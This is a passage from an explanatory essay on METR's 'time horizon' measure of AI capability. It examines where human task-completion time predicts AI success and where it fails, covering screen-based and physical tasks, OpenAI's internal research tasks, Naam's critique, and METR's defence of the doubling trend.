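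BRIDGE (2026) uses the conversion in the opposite direction, to predict human times from models' results. That would save a lot of money, since the original collection took more than 2,500 hours of human attempts. The prediction works only where the curve is steep. If a task's difficulty for AI falls in the flat region, we can't tell from the models' results whether it would take a person two minutes or half an hour. Human times predicted this way also can't be evidence that tasks have the same order of difficulty for people and AI systems, because the method assumes that they do.

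### Where the conversion changes or breaks down

Outside software, human completion time may still predict AI success, but the same completion time may correspond to a different success rate than it does in software. It may also not predict AI success at all.

The first happens when models operate a computer by looking at the screen. Kwa reports that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, while horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceive poorly. A model with a two-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of about one to three minutes on such tasks. It would then fail more often on a screen task that takes people ten minutes than on a programming task that takes them an hour. In the puzzle families, too, the order of difficulty was the same for people and models within each family but reversed between families.

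Horizons are even shorter for physical tasks. Kwa estimates Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, at a time when the best models had a horizon of several hours in software. The relation between human completion time and difficulty for AI differs across these fields, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

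The second kind of change is more damaging. When METR applied the method to questions about videos, human time correlated only weakly with AI success, and METR doubted that the horizon was a sound measure there. OpenAI found no correlation between the price of freelance programming jobs and a model's success on them. Kwa expected price to be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours and says he still doesn't know why it failed. Clients may be paying for urgency or rare expertise as well as time.

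Mertens and colleagues (2026) examined a much broader range of work in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asking workers to evaluate AI on thousands of tasks from the labour market. Nguyen and Fithian report that human time was a poor predictor of AI success on these tasks. They add that the tasks may still have an order of difficulty that AI systems share, in which case human time would be the wrong way to find it.

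Even among software tasks, human completion time doesn't capture everything that makes a task hard for AI. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 features of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the solver works. Among tasks that took humans equally long, the models did worse on the messier ones, but their performance on messier and cleaner tasks improved at a similar rate.

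### Horizons on real work

Companies have begun to publish success rates for the work they give to AI. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help. The agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and on 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. This gap is evidence against human time as a general scale only if the two kinds of work take people about equally long. If monitoring tasks are mostly short, a single relationship between human time and AI success rate could produce the same gap.

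Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such data discredit extrapolations of METR's chart. He estimates METR-style horizons for the companies' models from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, the estimated horizon is 33 times as long as the horizon on internal work at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. His figures imply that the horizon on internal work is about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

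The comparison is a strong reason not to assume that a benchmark horizon carries over to ordinary work, but the factor of 33 has several possible sources. One of the two figures compared is an extrapolation rather than a measurement. The human times may also be for different kinds of people. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know the project, the contractors' times on METR's code suggest that this difference alone could account for a factor of 5 to 18. Some of the tasks that employees give an AI may also be impossible or badly specified, whereas METR designs its tasks to have clear instructions and a definite test of success.

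The OpenAI figures suggest that human time predicts success less sharply in real work. A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours puts the 50% horizon at roughly two hours, about ten times Naam's figure for the 80% horizon. In METR's original collection, the 50% horizon was only four to six times the 80% horizon. A larger ratio means that success falls more gradually as tasks get longer, as one would expect if features other than length had more influence on success.

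### What METR still defends

Barry, a METR staff member, estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. The length estimates for the longest tasks are probably too high, since the highest values in noisy data tend to be overestimates. He thinks correcting for this could reduce the estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25–40%, but considers that figure very uncertain.

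The curve can also mislead. Barry changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Its results were now strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the original curve shallow, which stretched it towards longer tasks. Removing those failures made the curve steeper and nearly doubled the 80% horizon. A measure of difficulty or ability should not behave like this, although METR's interval for the model is much wider than the change.

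Barry regards the choice of tasks as a larger source of uncertainty than any of these statistical choices, and he calls human time "a very imperfect proxy for difficulty-for-models". Enlarging its task collection led METR to conclude that it needed to define more clearly which tasks the horizon is supposed to represent. Kwa adds that designers mostly write tasks that current models can't do but may be able to do within a year or two, which could bias the collection.

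Kwa still defends the trend. He considers the rate of growth, one doubling every six to seven months over the long run, far more important than the horizon of any one model. The rate is less sensitive to error because if all human times are too long by the same factor, every horizon rises by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports him. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

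An error that grows with task length would not cancel in this way. If METR's stronger engineers tended to attempt the harder tasks, those tasks would look too short, and the real growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data. Kwa replies to such worries that task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so even an error related to length would not change the long-run doubling time much. He is less confident about the acceleration in 2025, because the times for most of the longer tasks were estimated, not measured.

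Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth either. They question what it means, because a steady doubling of human time is a steady gain in ability only where the conversion from time to ability is a straight line. For horizons of months or years, that conversion is not yet defined. The tasks behind Kwa's estimates are all self-contained, whereas people usually spend months on projects that involve colleagues and a manager. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets regular feedback for three years, or one who works alone. He says the question has no right answer without tasks that include such feedback.
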